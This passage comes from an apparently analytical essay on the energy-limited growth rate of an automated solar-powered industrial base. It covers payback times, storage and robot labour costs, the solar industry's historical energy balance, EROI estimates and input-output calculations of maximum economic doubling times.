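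Bountiful Energy's rule counts too little of the energy that other transport requires. A base that makes twice as many panels has to move twice as much quartz, glass and steel, so it needs more trucks, railways and ships. Life-cycle assessments normally include the fuel for this freight, but not always the vehicles and tracks.

The rule also settles how to count the electricity that nuclear power uses, a question that Weißbach and colleagues found awkward. They treat electricity for a plant's own pumps as lost output but electricity for enriching its fuel at another site as an investment. In a growth calculation, nearly all of this electricity is a running input, wherever it is used. Their formula for payback time divides the energy needed for construction and dismantling by output minus running inputs. This is nearly the same as Bountiful Energy's replication time, so it suits a growth limit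 better than the primary-energy formula that their critics prefer.

Switzerland's low solar output matters less for growth than the dispute suggests, because a panel industry could expand in a sunny desert first and then, as Bountiful Energy points out, export its panels.

### The energy cost of machine labour

Robots and computers replace the workers, and a larger base needs more of them. Both take energy to make and to run.

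Ferroni and Hopkirk quote an industry figure of ten jobs per megawatt of solar power, covering installation, operation and dismantling. If a job means one person's work for a year of 1,800 hours, that is 18 hours per kilowatt, or 36 if doubled to allow for mines and factories. Nobody has measured how many hours robots would need, so this estimate assumes they would also need 36. It also assumes that a robot draws 0.5 kW, that the computers controlling it draw another 1 kW, and that making the robot and its share of the computers takes 10,000 kWh.

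Running the robots takes 54 kWh for each kilowatt of panels. Making them takes less, because each robot works on many panels. A robot that works 8,000 hours a year can supply the labour for about 220 kilowatts of panels a year. If the whole base grows at about 0.47 a year, the number of robots has to grow at the same rate. At 10,000 kWh per robot, making the new robots then takes 0.47 × 10,000 / 220, or about 21 kWh, for each new kilowatt of panels. Running and making the robots together take 75 kWh, or 6% of the energy used to make panels with a one-year payback.

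Human labour appears to use far more energy when analysts convert wages into energy. The American economy uses about 28.6 trillion kWh of primary energy a year, or around 100 kWh per hour worked, most of it for homes, cars and everything else that workers and their families use. A robot in this example uses 1.5 kWh of electricity an hour. Even allowing for the difference between fuel and electricity, replacing people with machines removes most of the energy counted for labour.

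The assumption about computing is the least certain. If the computers drew 10 kW per robot instead of 1 kW, running the robots would take 378 kWh per kilowatt of panels, almost a third of the energy used to make the panels. Today's AI models run on chips that draw a lot of power, but the chips can serve many robots at once. Nobody knows how much computing a robot that could build a solar farm would need.

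### Storage or idle nights

Factories that run on solar power alone must either store electricity for the night or shut down. Shutting down requires no storage, but the machines would work only about a third of the time, so the industrial base would need roughly three times as many to make the same number of panels. Some equipment, such as smelters and glass furnaces, also can't stop easily.

A mixture of approaches is likely to be best. Grinding, crushing and making hydrogen could run mostly by day. Tanks of hot material could keep furnaces warm overnight and would take less energy to build than batteries. Gas turbines could cover long cloudy spells, though the base would need fuel for them. They would take little energy to build, only 25 kWh per square metre of panel in Ferroni and Hopkirk's accounts.

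Reactors would suit such a base better than they suit a city. Nuclear plants can't easily follow demand that falls at night, as Raugei and colleagues point out, but factories that run around the clock have nearly constant demand.

### A one-year payback with the missing costs added

Suppose one kilowatt of panels yields 1,300 kWh a year and took 1,300 kWh to make and install. Counting only that energy, the number of panels could double in 8.3 months, or in about 12 months with a half-year delay. The table adds storage, power lines, access roads and machine labour in three cases. The figures for the energy used to make batteries and power lines are round-number assumptions in each case.

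In the middle case, the factories run day and night, so about 60% of the electricity passes through batteries. An average day's output is 3.6 kWh, so a battery that can use 90% of its capacity needs 2.4 kWh of capacity. Making the battery takes about 475 kWh, at 200 kWh per kilowatt-hour of capacity. Batteries lose a tenth of the electricity that passes through them, or 6% of the output. Power lines lose another 3% and maintenance robots use 1%, which leaves 1,170 kWh a year.

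In the favourable case, the panels stand next to the factories, which do much of their work by day, so only 30% of the electricity passes through batteries. The batteries take half as much energy to make, and the robots work twice as fast. The unfavourable case includes two days of storage and 50% more panels to cover seasons with less sun. Weißbach and colleagues make the same allowances for solar thermal plants in deserts. This case also includes long power lines, small plants that each need their own road, and 10 kW of computing per robot.

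| Energy per useful kilowatt of panels | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels and their equipment (kWh) | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,950 |
| Batteries (kWh) | 120 | 475 | 1,580 |
| Power lines (kWh) | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| Access roads (kWh) | 5 | 5 | 160 |
| Machine labour (kWh) | 40 | 75 | 580 |
| Total before first power (kWh) | 1,495 | 1,955 | 4,570 |
| Yearly output after losses (kWh) | 1,248 | 1,170 | 1,144 |
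| Replication time (years) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Shortest doubling time, no delay (months) | 10 | 14 | 33 |
| Shortest doubling time, half-year delay (months) | 14 | 18 | 37 |

With the half-year delay, counting the missing energy costs raises the shortest doubling time from about 12 months to 18, with a range from a little over one year to about three. Storage has the largest effect. Adding only the two-day battery to the middle case raises the doubling time without the delay from 14 months to 22. Extra panels for weak seasons would raise it to 18 or 19 months, and the more power-hungry computers would raise it to about 16.

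A base in a cloudy country would double much more slowly. Making ten days' worth of batteries would take about 7,900 kWh per kilowatt, six times the energy needed to make the panels. With twice as many panels, the fleet would need about six years to double. The base would do better to import power, burn gas in cloudy weeks or build somewhere sunnier.

These energy costs also change how solar compares with other sources. If we count only the panels, solar with a payback time of 0.8 years doubles in about 10 months, faster than reactors, which take 15. Adding the middle case's batteries, lines, roads and robots raises solar's doubling time to about 16 months, while adding lines and robots would barely change the doubling time for reactors.

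## Checking the limit against the growth of the solar industry

The growth limits calculated so far are for hypothetical fleets. The solar industry has grown fast for fifty years, and its record shows how close a real fleet has come to the limit.

The formula for the reinvested share, s = gT, also works as an accounting identity for any fleet, whoever supplies the energy. If capacity grows by a fraction g in a year, and each new unit takes T years of its own output to make, the year's expansion uses energy equal to about gT of the fleet's annual output. For a fleet that grows 30% a year with a 1.2-year payback, the share is 36% if output stays at its level at the start of the year, or 31% after allowing for growth during the year. A share above 100% means that other power stations supply the difference.

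### The years of deficit

Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University made this calculation for the world's solar industry in *Energy Balance of the Global Photovoltaic (PV) Industry* (2013). They combined estimates of how much electricity panels produce where they are installed, a meta-analysis of the energy used to make and install them, and data on how that energy use had fallen. They found that in about 2008 the industry used 75% more energy than its panels produced, according to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013). Most of the energy it used came from fossil fuels, according to *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (Golden, 2013).

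World solar capacity grew by roughly 70% in 2008, a continuous rate of 0.53 per year. If the industry used 175% as much energy as its panels produced, their energy payback time was about 3.3 years. Panels with that payback time could not have doubled in capacity in less than 27 months using only their own output. The industry was able to double about every 16 months because it also used energy from other sources.

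Dale and Benson thought it slightly more likely than not that 2012 was the turning point. The NESS (2013), a sceptics' blog, summarises their result as a 50% chance that the industry produced more energy than it used that year, with its accumulated energy deficit made up by 2020. Slower growth probably contributed more to the change than better panels did. *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (IEA PVPS, 2026) lists 32 gigawatts (GW) of capacity added worldwide in 2011 and 30 GW in 2012. Capacity was about 40 GW at the start of 2011, so it grew by 80% that year and 42% the next. With an unchanged payback time of 2.5 years, the industry's energy use would have fallen from 147% of its output to 87%.

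The solar industry can produce more energy than it uses in one year and still not have made up its earlier deficits. Louwen, van Sark and colleagues (2016), in *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance*, compared the industry's cumulative energy use since 1975 with its panels' estimated output, both in primary energy equivalent. To estimate the energy used for each year's panels, they collected 40 life-cycle assessments from 1976 to 2014 and fitted a curve to the energy needed per watt as world capacity grew. That energy fell by 12% to 13% with each doubling of capacity, close to Fraunhofer's estimate. In their more realistic scenario, the panels' total output had caught up with the industry's total energy use by about 2011.

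Few people had measured the panels' total output, so Louwen and colleagues tried two assumptions about the performance ratio. In the realistic scenario it rises from 50% in 1975 to 80% in 2015, and in the pessimistic one it stays at 50%, which delays energy payback to shortly before 2015. They also recalculated the payback date 10,000 times with slightly different curves to allow for the scatter among the studies. The 95% range is 1997 to 2015 in the realistic scenario and 2009 to 2018 in the pessimistic one, although elsewhere the paper gives 2017 as the latest date. Official statistics were little help. For example, United Nations data for 1992 imply that American panels yielded more than 17,000 kWh per kilowatt, about twice what a panel would produce if the noon sun shone day and night.

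The two studies give different dates for the end of the industry's energy deficit, and the main reason seems to be that they imply different payback times. For panels made in 2008, the Louwen curve implies 2.0 to 2.5 years, while Dale and Benson's figures imply 3.3 years. Sunlight explains part of the gap, since the shorter figures assume a sunny site and the leading market at the time was Germany, which is less sunny. Both studies find that the industry was in deficit in 2008 and that by 2013 it had left deficit or was about to.

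Louwen and colleagues also describe earlier attempts to set a limit on solar's growth rate. The usual rule was that growth should stay below 1/T, and one study of India in 2004 put the sustainable rate for monocrystalline panels at about 7% a year. That study assumed that the energy needed to make a panel would stay constant. World capacity grew by an average of 45% a year from 1975 to 2015, and the industry probably still made back the energy it had used, because growth slowed and panels came to take less energy to make. A fleet with access to outside power can therefore exceed the limit for decades.

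### The nuclear warnings of the 1970s

In 1974 and 1975, John Price, writing for Friends of the Earth in London, and Peter Chapman of the Open University warned that a fast-growing nuclear programme could consume its own output, because building new stations would use power from the finished ones. At the time, many countries planned to double their nuclear capacity every few years.

Construction time matters much more for nuclear power than for solar, so the share of output must account for the construction time D and becomes g × T × e^(gD). World nuclear capacity rose from about 17 GW in 1970 to 70 GW in 1975, doubling every two and a half years. With the payback time of 0.1 years estimated earlier and six years of construction, the share was about 15% if builders spent all the energy at the start. Enriching the fuel by gaseous diffusion took another 4% or so. If stations took three times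 as much energy to build, construction alone would have used 46%. If capacity had doubled every 18 months, construction would have used 74% even with the 0.1-year payback time.

Price and Chapman were right about the mechanism, and its importance depended on how much energy a station took to build and how fast the programme grew. The nuclear industry disputed their energy figures, but orders fell before the dispute was resolved, and slower growth kept the effect small. Capacity reached about 245 GW in the ten years after 1975, doubling every five and a half years, and at that rate construction used about 3% of output.

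The engineer Joshua Pearce later called the idea "energy cannibalism", in work from the late 2000s on how fast nuclear power could grow and still reduce emissions. In 2011 the physicist Tom Murphy used "energy trap" for a related problem, in which a society with shrinking fuel supplies has to use some of its remaining energy to build replacements. If fuel supply falls by 2% a year and the replacement has an energy payback time of four years, filling each year's gap takes 8% of current supply. The society therefore has 10% less energy for other uses at first, and is tempted to put off building.

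### The sum for 2024 to 2026

The table applies the identity to recent years. Capacity and additions for 2024 and 2025 come from IEA PVPS. The 2025 output of about 2,800 terawatt-hours (TWh), 600 more than in 2024, is the International Energy Agency's figure, reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The 2026 additions are BloombergNEF's forecast from the end of November, reported in Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). The 2026 output assumes the same yield per kilowatt as in 2025. The shares use two values for the energy input per kilowatt, 1,031 kWh, which is the total from the earlier table of inputs, and 1,300 kWh, which allows for more energy in the inverter, mounting and cables.

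| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at start of year (GW) | 1,674 | 2,276 | 2,973 |
| Added during the year (GW) | 602 | 698 | 556 |
| Growth over the year | 36% | 31% | 19% |
| Solar output (TWh) | 2,200 | 2,800 | 3,470 |
| Share of output used for expansion, at 1,031 kWh per kW | 28% | 26% | 17% |
| The same, at 1,300 kWh per kW | 36% | 32% | 21% |
| Doubling time at that pace (years) | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4.0 |

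The solar industry now uses between a sixth and a third of its electricity output to build new panels. With the slowdown in 2026, the factories use less, so output rises by about 670 TWh while the surplus left for other uses rises by about 820 TWh.

The capacity figures are uncertain. Of the 698 GW for 2025, official and industry sources document 608 GW, and IEA PVPS experts estimate the other 90 GW. Much of the uncertainty concerns large Chinese plants, whose owners report inverter output rather than the larger panel capacity. Solarserver's *IEA-PVPS-Bericht* (2026) gives a revised total of 690 GW, while IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts the total at only a little over 600 GW. With 605 GW, the share for 2025 would be 22% at the lower energy figure. BloombergNEF's count for 2025 was also lower than IEA PVPS's, so the 2026 column probably understates growth by about a percentage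 point.

Dividing output by average capacity gives a yield of about 1,070 kWh per kilowatt in 2025, well below the 1,300 assumed earlier. Grid operators switch some panels off at midday, many panels are old or badly placed, and some of the counted capacity may have been waiting for a connection. At this yield, the payback time in delivered electricity is about 0.97 years rather than 0.79.

Any energy deficit from the solar industry's early growth is now small compared with its annual surplus. Low-tech Magazine's *How sustainable is PV solar power* (2015) claimed that the industry's cumulative energy balance was still negative because of where panels were made and installed. In 2015 that was just possible, at the pessimistic end of the Louwen ranges. But the industry had installed only about 180 GW by the end of 2014. At a high estimate of 3,500 kWh per kilowatt, making all of it took about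 630 TWh, less than a third of the surplus for 2025 alone.

### Observed doubling times and the limit

Solar capacity doubled from 1 to 2 terawatts in the two years to November 2024, according to Ember figures in PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025*. With an energy payback time of 0.97 years and a half-year delay, the shortest possible doubling time is about 11.5 months. So at its fastest in recent years, the industry grew about half as fast as its energy balance would have allowed.

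The 18-month limit for a base that supplies its own storage, lines and labour is much closer to the observed doubling time of two years, but the comparison is not fair because today's panels rely mostly on the existing grid instead of new storage and lines. Solarserver reports that Europe and the United States added 79 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2025. They added about 111 GW of panels, counting only the European Union for Europe. That is 0.7 kWh of storage per kilowatt of panels, less than a third of what the self-supplied base would need.

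Factories have multiplied at nearly the same pace as panels. Fraunhofer ISE reports that yearly module production rose 14-fold in the decade to 2024, a doubling time of 2.6 years. Yearly installations can grow much faster for a short time, as in 2023, when they rose by 93%. Production could rise that fast partly because factories had spare capacity. IEA PVPS estimates that existing plants need a market of about 1 terawatt a year to stay busy, so roughly 30% of capacity was still idle in 2025.

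To grow at the energy limit, the industry would have had to install about 3,100 GW in 2026, three times what those factories could make. This would have taken energy equivalent to about 9% of the world's electricity, a large share but not impossible for the grid to supply up front. Factory capacity would have limited growth well before energy did.

The solar industry's growth does not confirm the limit. Before about 2011 the industry sometimes grew faster than the energy from its own panels could support, because it also used energy from the grid. Since then it has grown more slowly, for reasons that have little to do with energy. A real test would need an industry that ran its mines, smelters and panel factories on its own panels and reinvested nearly all of its output, and nobody has tried this at scale. The record does show that manufacturing and installation capacity can double in two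 to three years with human workers, which is evidence about the other constraints on growth.

### What held growth back

Demand has been the main constraint on solar growth. Bountiful Energy argued in 2023 that payback times already allowed extremely fast growth, and that energy supply grew slowly because the rest of the economy did. Events in 2026 support this. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects solar additions to fall to 547 GW, the first drop in more than a decade. BloombergNEF forecasts 556 GW. Both attribute the drop to China, which in June 2025 stopped paying solar plants fixed prices and made them compete in auctions. Midday prices collapsed in provinces with a lot of solar power, and Joule Post reports that developers postponed projects that would earn less than 6.5% or 8% a year.

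Forecasters expect the slower pace to last, though BloombergNEF, quoted in Joule Post, says most analysts underestimated solar for nearly two decades before 2026. The IEA forecasts 3.6 TW of new solar PV from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). If that is right, capacity will double in a little over five years, and expansion will use about 13% of solar's energy output.

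Money does not seem to have been scarce. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026), from the European Commission's research centre, finds that investment in solar fell by 11.5% in 2025 while additions rose by more than 15%, so each gigawatt cost about 23% less. Chinese panel prices had fallen by more than 60% since early 2023, which hurt manufacturers. IEA PVPS finds that in a growing number of markets, permits, grid connections and the risk of having to switch off now hold projects back more than panel prices do.

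Labour has not been the tightest constraint on growth at the present pace, but it would be at a faster pace. Solarserver puts employment in the industry at about 8.2 million jobs, or 12 for each megawatt added in 2025. At that ratio, installing 3,100 GW in a year would take about 37 million people, and the industry would have to train about another 37 million for the following year.

An automated base would avoid some of these constraints. Demand would come from its own machines, and robots would replace the 37 million workers, using a modest amount of energy if the earlier estimate of machine labour is right. It would not need lenders, but its owners could still decide to consume the output instead of reinvesting it. The midday glut would remain, so the base would still have to store power or leave its factories idle at night. If its factories stood next to its panels, it could avoid the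 queue for grid connections, but it would still have to build its own power lines.

Permits are the hardest to predict because they depend on governments. At today's efficiency, 3,100 GW of panels cover about 13,000 square kilometres, and with the gaps between rows they would occupy perhaps 30,000, about the area of Belgium. A base that kept growing at the energy limit would need roughly twice as much land the next year.

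## Extending the limit from generators to the whole economy

The solar industry buys its glass, trucks and cranes from an economy that grows far more slowly than it does. An automated industrial base would have to make all of these itself, and each new steelworks would take energy to build and more to run. Energy analysts have tried to account for this by comparing all the energy a society obtains with the energy it uses to obtain it. Input-output tables are more detailed because they also include the steel, machinery and services that each industry needs.

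### Energy return for a whole society

Society-wide EROI is the energy a society gets from all its sources in a year, divided by the energy its energy industry uses that year. At a ratio of 10, the industry uses a tenth as much energy as it supplies.

The ratio depends on where the analyst measures the supply. At the mine mouth or wellhead, the supply is coal, oil and gas as they leave the ground. At the final stage, it is petrol, electricity and piped gas as they reach customers, and the energy used by refineries, power stations and pipelines counts as an input. At the useful stage, it is the motion, heat and light that customers get from them.

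Suppose drilling uses 3 units of energy to bring up 100 units of oil, which gives an EROI of 33. If refining and delivery use another 10 units and 90 reach the pump, the EROI at the final stage is 90/13, or about 7. Car engines turn roughly a quarter of the petrol into motion, so the EROI at the useful stage is about 1.7.

Published energy returns on investment for fossil fuels are typically above 25, but these are measured where the fuel is extracted, as Brockway, Owen and Brand-Correa (2019) point out in *Estimation of global final-stage energy-return-on-investment for fossil fuels*. For 1995 to 2011 they found a world average of about 30 at that stage and only about 6 at the final stage, when the energy reaches users as fuel or electricity. For electricity the ratio was as low as 3, according to pvbuzz's *ROI for fossil fuels much closer to renewable energy*. The final-stage average fell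 by roughly 23% over the 16 years, according to the University of Leeds' *Fossil fuels offer a poor return on energy investment*. If it ended at 6, it began near 7.8, so the energy industry's own use rose from about 13% of the energy it supplied to about 17%.

In *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels*, Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues (2024) found that fossil fuels had an EROI of about 3.5 at the useful stage for 1971 to 2020, compared with about 8.5 at the final stage. They calculated that renewable electricity would need a final-stage EROI of about 4.6 to leave society with as much useful energy as fossil fuels do. This is lower than fossil fuels' 8.5 because electric motors and heat pumps waste less energy than engines and boilers.

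A solar panel delivers electricity, so its EROI is a final-stage figure and is not comparable with a figure of 30 for coal at the mine mouth. Solar has a replication time of 1.7 years when the batteries, power lines and robots of the middle case described earlier are included. Over a 25-year life, that gives an EROI of about 15, well above 4.6.

### Claims of a minimum for growth

An EROI of N leaves the rest of society a fraction 1 − 1/N of the energy supplied. A fall in EROI from 50 to 10 lowers this share from 98% to 90%, but a fall from 5 to 2 lowers it from 80% to 50%. This steep drop at low ratios is the "net energy cliff" mentioned earlier. Several researchers have tried to estimate how low EROI can fall while an economy still grows.

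In 2016, the economists Florian Fizaine and Victor Court made the best-known estimate of the EROI an economy needs to grow. They compared American energy spending with economic growth between 1960 and 2010, and concluded that the economy stopped growing when energy took more than about 11% of national income. From this share and the amount of energy the economy needed per dollar of output, they calculated a minimum EROI of about 11.

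That figure depends heavily on the conversion. An economy that used half as much energy per dollar of output could afford twice the energy price, so its minimum EROI would be roughly half as high. The evidence on spending also comes largely from the oil shocks of the 1970s, when prices jumped before households and firms could adjust. A slow decline in EROI might do much less harm than a sudden rise in prices. And if Brockway and colleagues are right, the world economy grew by roughly 3% a year between 1995 and 2011 with a final-stage ratio well below 11. A minimum EROI can therefore be compared only with an actual EROI measured at the same stage and in the same way.

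Other estimates of the minimum differ widely. Lemoine lists 5 from Charles Hall and colleagues in 2009, about 10 from Hall and Kent Klitgaard in 2012, and 1.1 to 15 from Adam Brandt in 2017. This range suggests that there is no single minimum. A society that uses energy efficiently, or that is content with less of everything else, can manage with a lower ratio.

An automated base has no households to heat or hospitals to run, so it lacks most of what these minimums are meant to protect. It can grow as long as its generators return more energy than it takes to replace them and the rest of the base, though the growth may be slow.

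### Forecasts of a falling ratio

In 2019, Iñigo Capellán-Pérez and colleagues simulated a rapid worldwide switch to renewable electricity by 2060. In their model, the energy system's EROI falls from about 12 to about 3 by the middle of the century, then settles near 5. Lemoine reports that Ted Trainer's 2018 estimate for a renewable system was also about 5. These values are below most proposed minimums, so some analysts fear that the transition would end growth.

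Faster construction causes part of such a fall. A fleet of panels with a one-year payback and a 25-year life needs 4% of its panels replaced each year if it is not growing, so its yearly ratio of energy supplied to energy invested is 25. With identical panels, the ratio is 14 at a growth rate of 5% a year and 3.3 at 30%. A fleet growing at its maximum rate reinvests all the energy it supplies and has a ratio of one.

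The University of Leeds page similarly states that the ratio for renewables should rise once the infrastructure is in place. Building that infrastructure doesn't explain the long-run value of 5 in the Capellán-Pérez simulation, which probably depends mostly on the model's assumptions about panels, storage and spare capacity. Bjarne Steffen and colleagues in 2018, and Mark Diesendorf and Thomas Wiedmann in 2020, argued that renewables already have a fairly high EROI that will keep rising as the technology improves. Aramendia and colleagues found that published estimates for renewables exceed their threshold of 4.6, even after allowing for variable output.

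These ratios, like the EROI of a single generator, do not determine a doubling time. A yearly ratio of 5 could describe a fleet with a one-year payback that doubles every three and a half years, or one with the same payback that is not growing because its generators wear out after five years. The inverse of the yearly ratio is the share of energy that a society now invests in its energy supply. Converting that share into a growth rate requires a payback time.

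### A payback time for every industry

Energy is only one of the things an economy must produce to expand. Steelworks need steel, and machine tools are made with machine tools. Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s to track these dependencies. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points.

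American statisticians collect the underlying data every five years, and the latest detailed tables describe about 400 industries in 2017. For each industry, they list the dollars of each input it buys per dollar of output. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns, and other statistics show how quickly these wear out.

Binder's calculation adds two industries, one that makes robots and one that runs computers, and charges every other industry for machine labour in proportion to the wages it used to pay. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees. Binder then removes the offices, management services and other costs that exist only because businesses employ people. He also assumes factories run at the rate their managers told the Census Bureau they could sustain in a national emergency.

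The payback time of solar electricity, in years, is the total electricity used to build new solar plants divided by the plants' yearly output. That total includes the electricity used by suppliers of panels, frames, cables and construction work, by the firms that sell those suppliers glass and aluminium, and so on up the supply chain. Each round of suppliers adds less than the one before, and the total converges to a finite amount. The same calculation gives a payback time for steel, counted in steel, or for machine tools, counted in machine tools.

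Because the tables cover every purchase, they include inputs that a life-cycle assessment may leave out, such as repairs, insurance and wholesaling. They also avoid counting the energy in a plant's steel twice, which happens when an analyst multiplies the plant's full price by the economy's average energy use per dollar. However, the tables measure everything in dollars, and electricity prices differ between customers. In 2017, American factories paid about a third less per kilowatt-hour than the average customer, so a dollar's worth of electricity at a smelter represented more energy than a dollar of the power industry's total sales. This probably makes the payback time of electricity look somewhat too short.

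### Why one slow industry limits all the others

As with a fleet of panels, an industry with a payback time of T can't grow faster than 1/T. In balanced growth every industry expands at the same rate, so the industry with the longest payback time limits the growth of all of them.

The whole economy must grow more slowly than this limit, because the industry also has to supply everyone else. An invented economy with two industries, power and machinery, shows how large the difference can be. Each additional unit of yearly power output takes 0.1 units of power and 0.5 units of machinery to build. Each additional unit of yearly machinery output takes 2 units of power and 0.1 units of machinery. If P and M are the yearly outputs of the two industries and all output goes into growth, then

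P = g × (0.1 P + 2 M)

M = g × (0.5 P + 0.1 M)

Both industries have a payback time of 0.1 years, so either one considered alone would allow growth of 10 a year, or a doubling every 25 days. Both equations hold only if the economy makes twice as much power as machinery and g is 0.91 a year, a doubling every nine months. Growth is slower in the combined economy because each industry needs little of its own product but a lot of the other's.

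Real tables work the same way, with hundreds of equations. The requirements form a square matrix, and the maximum growth rate is one divided by its largest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales the one mix of outputs whose proportions it leaves unchanged. No entry in the matrix is negative, so setting some entries to zero cannot raise the largest eigenvalue. A growth rate calculated from a single payback time, with every other entry set to zero, is therefore never lower than the true maximum.

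This is useful because an analyst needs to know only one industry well to get a valid upper limit. But the limit may be far too high, as in the invented economy, where each payback time allows growth eleven times faster than the two industries can grow together.

### Nearly tight on solar power, loose on fossil fuels

The fourth part of Binder's series, from June 2026, gives payback times for an economy that uses today's mix of fuels and for one that replaces fossil fuels with electricity from large solar plants. The table below shows the growth rate each industry would allow on its own and the resulting doubling time. The payback time is one divided by the growth rate.

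| | Today's fuels: highest growth rate (per year) | Shortest doubling time | Solar electricity: highest growth rate (per year) | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 9.0 | 28 days | 88.6 | 3 days |
| Electricity | 12.3 | 21 days | 0.64 | 13 months |
| Machine tools | 12.6 | 20 days | 12.6 | 20 days |
| Iron and steel | 20.1 | 13 days | 19.0 | 13 days |
| Computing | 35.8 | 7 days | 35.6 | 7 days |
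| Whole economy | 1.15 | 7 months | 0.48 | 17 months |

Solar electricity has a payback time of 1.57 years, so an economy that runs on it cannot double in less than 13 months. The whole economy takes 17 months, because all the mines, mills, robots and computers together add about four months. It therefore grows at three-quarters of the rate that solar electricity alone would allow, and the payback time of its generators alone gives a fairly good estimate of its doubling time.

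With today's fuels, the same estimate would be far too short. Electricity alone would allow the economy to double in three weeks, and oil and gas in four, but the whole economy takes seven months. Energy again has the longest payback times, but only slightly, with electricity at 0.082 years and machine tools at 0.079. The chain of industries that supply one another slows growth, as in the invented economy.

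Binder tested this by making energy free in the version with today's fuels. The maximum growth rate rose from 1.15 to about 1.5, which shortens the doubling time from 7.2 months to 5.5. He did not report the same test for the solar version, but the other industries barely differ between the two versions, so its growth rate would presumably also be near 1.5. In that case, the need to build generators roughly triples the doubling time of a solar economy but adds only about a third to that of a fossil one.

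The invented economy behaves similarly if power plants take 1.5 units of power to build instead of 0.1. Power alone would then limit growth to 0.67 a year, and the two industries together grow at 0.49, a little under three-quarters of that limit. Halving the power plants' payback time to 0.75 years raises the joint rate to 0.68 rather than doubling it, because machinery still needs as much power as before. Reducing the energy needed to build generators would help a solar economy a great deal, but each further reduction would help less.

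Energy would limit fossil growth more tightly in practice than the table suggests. The calculation assumes that new capital starts work at once, but a gas plant takes about two years to build. With that delay, gas plants and their wells could double in about eight months at best, no faster than the whole economy in the table. Energy would then be nearly as tight a limit as it is for solar, unless robots built power stations much faster. Fossil growth would also run into the carbon dioxide problem after a few years.

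The input-output figure for solar, 1.57 years, is about twice the 0.79 years that the energy inputs of a modern Chinese panel imply, and close to the 1.7 years of the middle case with batteries, lines and robots. The closeness to 1.7 is partly luck, because the input-output figure describes panels without storage. More of the difference from 0.79 probably comes from American prices and from purchases that a list of materials omits.

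Binder's series may overestimate how fast a solar economy can grow. An earlier part of the series, which replaces fossil fuels with electricity, counts one unit of electricity as a substitute for three units of fuel. That ratio is about right for engines but too high for furnaces, such as those that make the glass in solar panels. If the June calculation uses the same ratio, an industrial economy with many furnaces would need more electricity than the model assumes and would grow more slowly.

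### How these rates fit with yearly doubling

Binder's August 2026 article gives longer doubling times than the series does for what look like the same two economies. With today's fuels, Binder's figure is roughly one year and the series' is seven months. With solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, Binder's is closer to two years than one and the series' is 17 months.

The article keeps 2017 production methods unchanged, including the buildings and services that firms buy for their employees. With robots working and factories running at emergency rates, the first part of the series finds a growth rate of 0.79 a year, or a doubling in about ten and a half months. The article also claims that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, which implies nearly the same rate at full reinvestment. Adding construction time and higher mining costs lowers the rate to 0.59,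 or a doubling in 14 months. The figure of "roughly one year" lies between these two doubling times.

The seven-month doubling time comes from removing the costs of human staff and ignoring construction time. The third part of the series puts construction time back in, but assumes that robots work around the clock and that nobody waits for permits. The growth rate then falls from 1.15 to 0.88 per year, and the doubling time rises from seven months to nine and a half.

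In the delay formula used earlier, that drop corresponds to an average wait of about three and a half months between spending and first output. The same wait would lower the solar economy's growth rate from 0.48 to 0.42 per year and lengthen its doubling time from 17 months to about 20. Batteries would lengthen it further. The solar figures from June and August are therefore compatible, and the longer one is the better guide to how fast an economy with today's solar technology could grow.

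According to the article, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computers would not slow growth much, because they make up a small part of total output. Binder also repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables, and found similar rates. Coarser tables tend to give slightly lower rates. For the United States, a table with 45 industries gives a rate about 11% lower than one with 398.

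Averaging can also hide a bottleneck. In the discussion of Binder's first part, one reader argued that the hardest thing to double every year would be the production of advanced computer chips, which needs long supply chains and takes years to expand. With today's fuels, computing is the least restrictive industry in the table, with a payback time of ten days. However, that figure is for the data centre business and the average cost of what it buys, so it is a poor guide to the few factories that can make the most advanced chips. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could build extra factories to make up for long lead times, but he acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail. His answer is more convincing for an economy that has already reached its fastest mix than for the first few doublings, before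 the extra chip factories are built.

### When solar power can sustain growth

In input-output tables, every product is assumed to have a fixed recipe. A growth economist would let firms change recipes as prices change, for example by using more energy and fewer workers when energy becomes cheap. Lemoine includes this substitution in a model of a solar-powered economy and asks when output per person could keep rising without new technology. He calls such growth "energy-fueled growth".

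In the model, firms make consumer goods, machinery and panels from labour, capital and energy. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily energy can replace labour and capital in making panels. If it is below one, a factory with plenty of power but too few workers gains little from more power. If it is above one, a factory could in principle make panels with energy alone.

With human workers and an elasticity of one or less, panels multiply no faster than the population in the long run, and output per person at best stays level. If the elasticity is below one and the panels are poor, energy becomes so scarce that output per person shrinks. Lemoine calls this "energy-scarce degrowth", and it is what people who warn of a net energy cliff have in mind.

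An elasticity above one makes steady growth possible if the panels return enough energy. As energy becomes abundant, it replaces labour and machinery in panel-making, until the panel fleet grows in proportion to its size. Energy per person then grows at the rate 1/T − λ − ρ, where T is the payback time of a panel made from energy alone, λ is the fraction of panels that wear out each year, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

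The energy part of this condition is easy to meet. Suppose that 4% of panels wear out each year, the population grows by 1% a year, people discount the future at 3% a year and the elasticity is 2. The model then produces lasting growth if T is less than about ten years. Making a panel without workers or machines would take more energy than making an ordinary one, but even if this raised the payback time from one year to five, the condition would still be met.

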